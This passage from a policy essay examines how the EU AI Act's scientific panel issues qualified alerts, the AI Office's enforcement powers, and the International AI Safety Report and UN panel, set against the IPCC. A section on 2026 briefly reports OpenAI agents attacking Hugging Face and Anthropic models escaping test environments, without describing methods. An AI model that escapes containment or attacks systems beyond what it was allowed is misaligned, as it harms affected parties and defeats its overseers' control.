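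The experts are formally independent of developers, but they depend heavily on the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house research service run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat checks for conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation. It pays experts only for work on tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it.

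### How a qualified alert works

A "qualified alert" is the panel's formal warning about a model. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two grounds for one. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. One sign that a model meets those conditions is the amount of computation used to train it, and it is presumed to meet them above 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations.

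The procedure has five steps:

1. Members gather evidence. If they need a developer's internal documents, the member leading the task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them, provided that a third of the panel agrees. With 60 members, that means 20. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give the panel its reasons.
2. They write the alert. It must name a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The Act does not ask for a probability, a size of harm or a period.
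3. A majority of all members, at least 31 of 60, votes to send it.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate it. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks begin only when it has received the answer.
5. The office either decides to use its powers, after informing a board of member states' representatives, or closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to explain why it closed one.

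The first and third steps work poorly together. Only the member leading the task and the two contributors may read documents the Commission obtains for them. An alert based on those documents would need at least 28 more votes from people who have not read them. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes an alert hardest to pass when the best evidence is confidential.

The AI Office can do much more than AISI if it decides to act. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Other articles let it demand information and request measures to reduce the risk.

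Under Article 90 the Commission "may" exercise these powers, so the office is not obliged to use any of them. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's introductory explanation, is more definite and describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But recitals only help courts interpret a law and do not create duties, so the panel cannot count on an investigation. This discretion leaves the response to an accountable authority, as the case for separation requires, but it also lets the authority decline to act without explaining itself publicly. Under the Red Book's scheme, American agencies could also have rejected their reviewers' criticism, but they would have had to discuss it in public.

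### The first months

No qualified alert was publicly known by early December 2026. The panel may still have sent one, because the duty to publish covers its "opinions or recommendations" and does not mention alerts by name.

The alert system had no experts to operate it for most of its first year in force. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year, but the Commission did not appoint the experts until June 2026.

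The incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic reported similar escapes during tests, were an obvious subject for an alert. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October. The panel then contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

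So the experts' advice reached the companies within a month, without a vote or a formal alert. This may well have been quicker, but the public can see only what the panel wanted to ask and has no record of what it thought of the danger.

Virkkunen said the questions were necessary because the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though the companies had sent the incident reports that the law requires. She added that developers do not always know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). An estimating body that relied on mandatory reports alone would therefore count too few incidents, even if no company hid any.

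Lawyers and officials also disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that it applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If a court disagrees with the official, the Commission could lose its powers over some of the most dangerous incidents. Forecasters could still publish a probability of such an escape, whether or not anyone has the power to prevent it.

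Outsiders also doubt that the Commission can check what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The right to demand source code is of limited use if an office has too few people who can examine it.

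### Can an alert replace a regular estimate?

An alert has an advantage over a published probability, which regulators can ignore indefinitely. The alert names one model, and the authority that receives it can order access to that model and must make a decision within two weeks.

But an alert is a yes-or-no forecast, and a majority vote can throw away much of what the panel knows. Suppose that 25 of the 60 members put the chance of a major attack with a certain model at 5% within a year, while the other 35 put it at 0.5%. All of them think that anything above 2% deserves an alert. The vote fails by 25 to 35, and the AI Office hears nothing. Yet the average of their estimates is

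(25 × 5% + 35 × 0.5%) / 60 = 2.4%,

which is above the level at which every member would have sent the alert. The median is only 0.5%, so a body that published a single figure could mislead people as well. It would need to show that the experts had split into two camps.

A year without an alert is also hard to interpret. The panel's members may think the risk is low, or they may have disagreed, lacked documents or had no time for unpaid work. A weekly figure that stayed at 0.5% would show that they still considered the risk low, although they could be wrong. When the first alert comes, nobody will have seen one before, and the earthquake commission warned against that kind of surprise in a crisis.

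Deployers get the least information from the system. A hospital that uses the model in question has no right to see the alert, and the alert would not give it a probability to compare with its own threshold. The hospital might first learn of the problem when the Commission restricts the model.

The panel could in principle publish estimates too, because its members may start other work within its remit on their own initiative. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in AI risk modelling depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update models. Some of the panel's members are suited to that work, including Anna Katariina Wisakanto, one of Jackson's co-authors. She and others have developed a method that traces how the features of an AI system could lead to harm in society, then sorts the risks into bands and records the assumptions behind each. But a weekly estimate needs permanent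 staff, and the panel's members have other jobs and the Commission pays them by the task.

### Two reports for the world's governments

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared scientific account of AI risk. The British government commissioned it after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. He leads the writers, and AISI provides the secretariat. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Governments can object through their nominees, but the writers decide what the report says.

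The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in a first full edition in January 2025. Because the field was moving so fast, the team published two short updates in October and November 2025, before the second edition in February 2026. The report describes what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It recommends no policies, and where experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, it describes the disagreement without giving its own probability. A minister can learn from it that the evidence of a danger is growing, but not whether the chance has risen from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 10%.

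In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a body with a broader membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General nominates them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The Assembly made the appointments in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, where most leading developers are based. The panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, covering the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Governments discuss the report but do not have to approve its text.

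Annual publication suits a review of the evidence but is far too slow for a deployer making decisions about an AI agent whose risk can change in a day.

The bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the international report and sits on AISI's advisory board and the EU's panel. This helps knowledge spread between the bodies, and few scientists have his standing. But when several public bodies warn of the same danger, readers should not count each warning as a separate opinion.

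### The climate panel and government approval

Both reports can be compared with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments nominate scientists and elect a bureau, which chooses the authors. The authors are volunteers and take several years to write each major assessment. Delegates from the member governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on every sentence. The authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters.

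The IPCC gives probabilities for many of its findings. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. A body overseen by nearly 200 governments can therefore publish probabilities, although most of the IPCC's concern the climate itself rather than the chance of a defined loss by a given date.

Critics say the process makes the reports too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The projection left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, which scientists could not yet estimate. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but anyone who took 59 centimetres as the worst case underestimated the danger. The historian Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists lean towards the least dramatic conclusion, partly because they fear accusations of alarmism.

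The scientists would be cautious in that way even if no governments were involved, but government delegates add a different kind of caution. In 2014 they removed from a summary several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments thought could be used against them in climate negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would see them.

Defenders of government approval argue that it commits governments to the text. A minister whose delegates accepted a sentence cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of activists, and the authors' power to refuse changes keeps the text consistent with the science. This argument has some merit, but the commitment can be weak. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming, two months after governments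 had approved its summary.

The AI reports did not need this approval, so Bengio's team could publish updates a month apart without waiting for dozens of delegations to agree on every line. Governments could not negotiate a new probability every week in any case. They could more sensibly agree in advance on which harms to estimate, a choice that should reflect their values, and then let the scientists make the estimates.

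### When a government wants a particular number

A publicly funded assessor does not depend on developers' fees, but the government that funds it has its own interests. It may want a low estimate because it hopes AI will bring growth, or because a high one would offend an ally. Italy's civil protection chief wanted to calm the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, although he had no commercial reason to do so.

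Like AISI, the AI Office has the problem of doing two jobs. The European Commission announced that the office was also inviting European AI companies to present their products to a network of centres that help businesses adopt digital technology. The EU's rules allow the Commission to withhold a panel opinion that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last ground is less specific than the other two, and could be used to withhold an estimate that appeared during trade talks with Washington.

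The four AI bodies have quite different protection against such pressure:

| Body | Appointments | Money | Publication | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No terms fixed by law | £66 million a year through its ministry | Publishes research, but no law guarantees it | By agreement with developers |
| EU scientific panel | Commission appoints for two years, renewable | No budget of its own | Commission must publish opinions, with exceptions | Only through the Commission |
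| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair | British government support | Writers control the text | None of its own |
| UN panel | General Assembly appoints for three years | UN secretariat support | One report a year | None of its own |

A fixed term protects an expert from dismissal for an unwelcome opinion. But the EU's terms are short and the Commission decides on renewal, so an expert who wants to stay has a reason to avoid annoying it. AISI's budget is the largest and the easiest for ministers to cut. The international report depends on evidence that others choose to release, although its writers have the most freedom over their text.

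Governments also sometimes want warnings. When Burnham's government published AISI's letter, Burnham was about to make AI safety a theme of Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter's warnings supported his case. Its publication is therefore little evidence of whether the government would have published a letter as promptly if it had carried the opposite message or embarrassed him. An estimate that ministers do not want will be a better test of AISI's independence.
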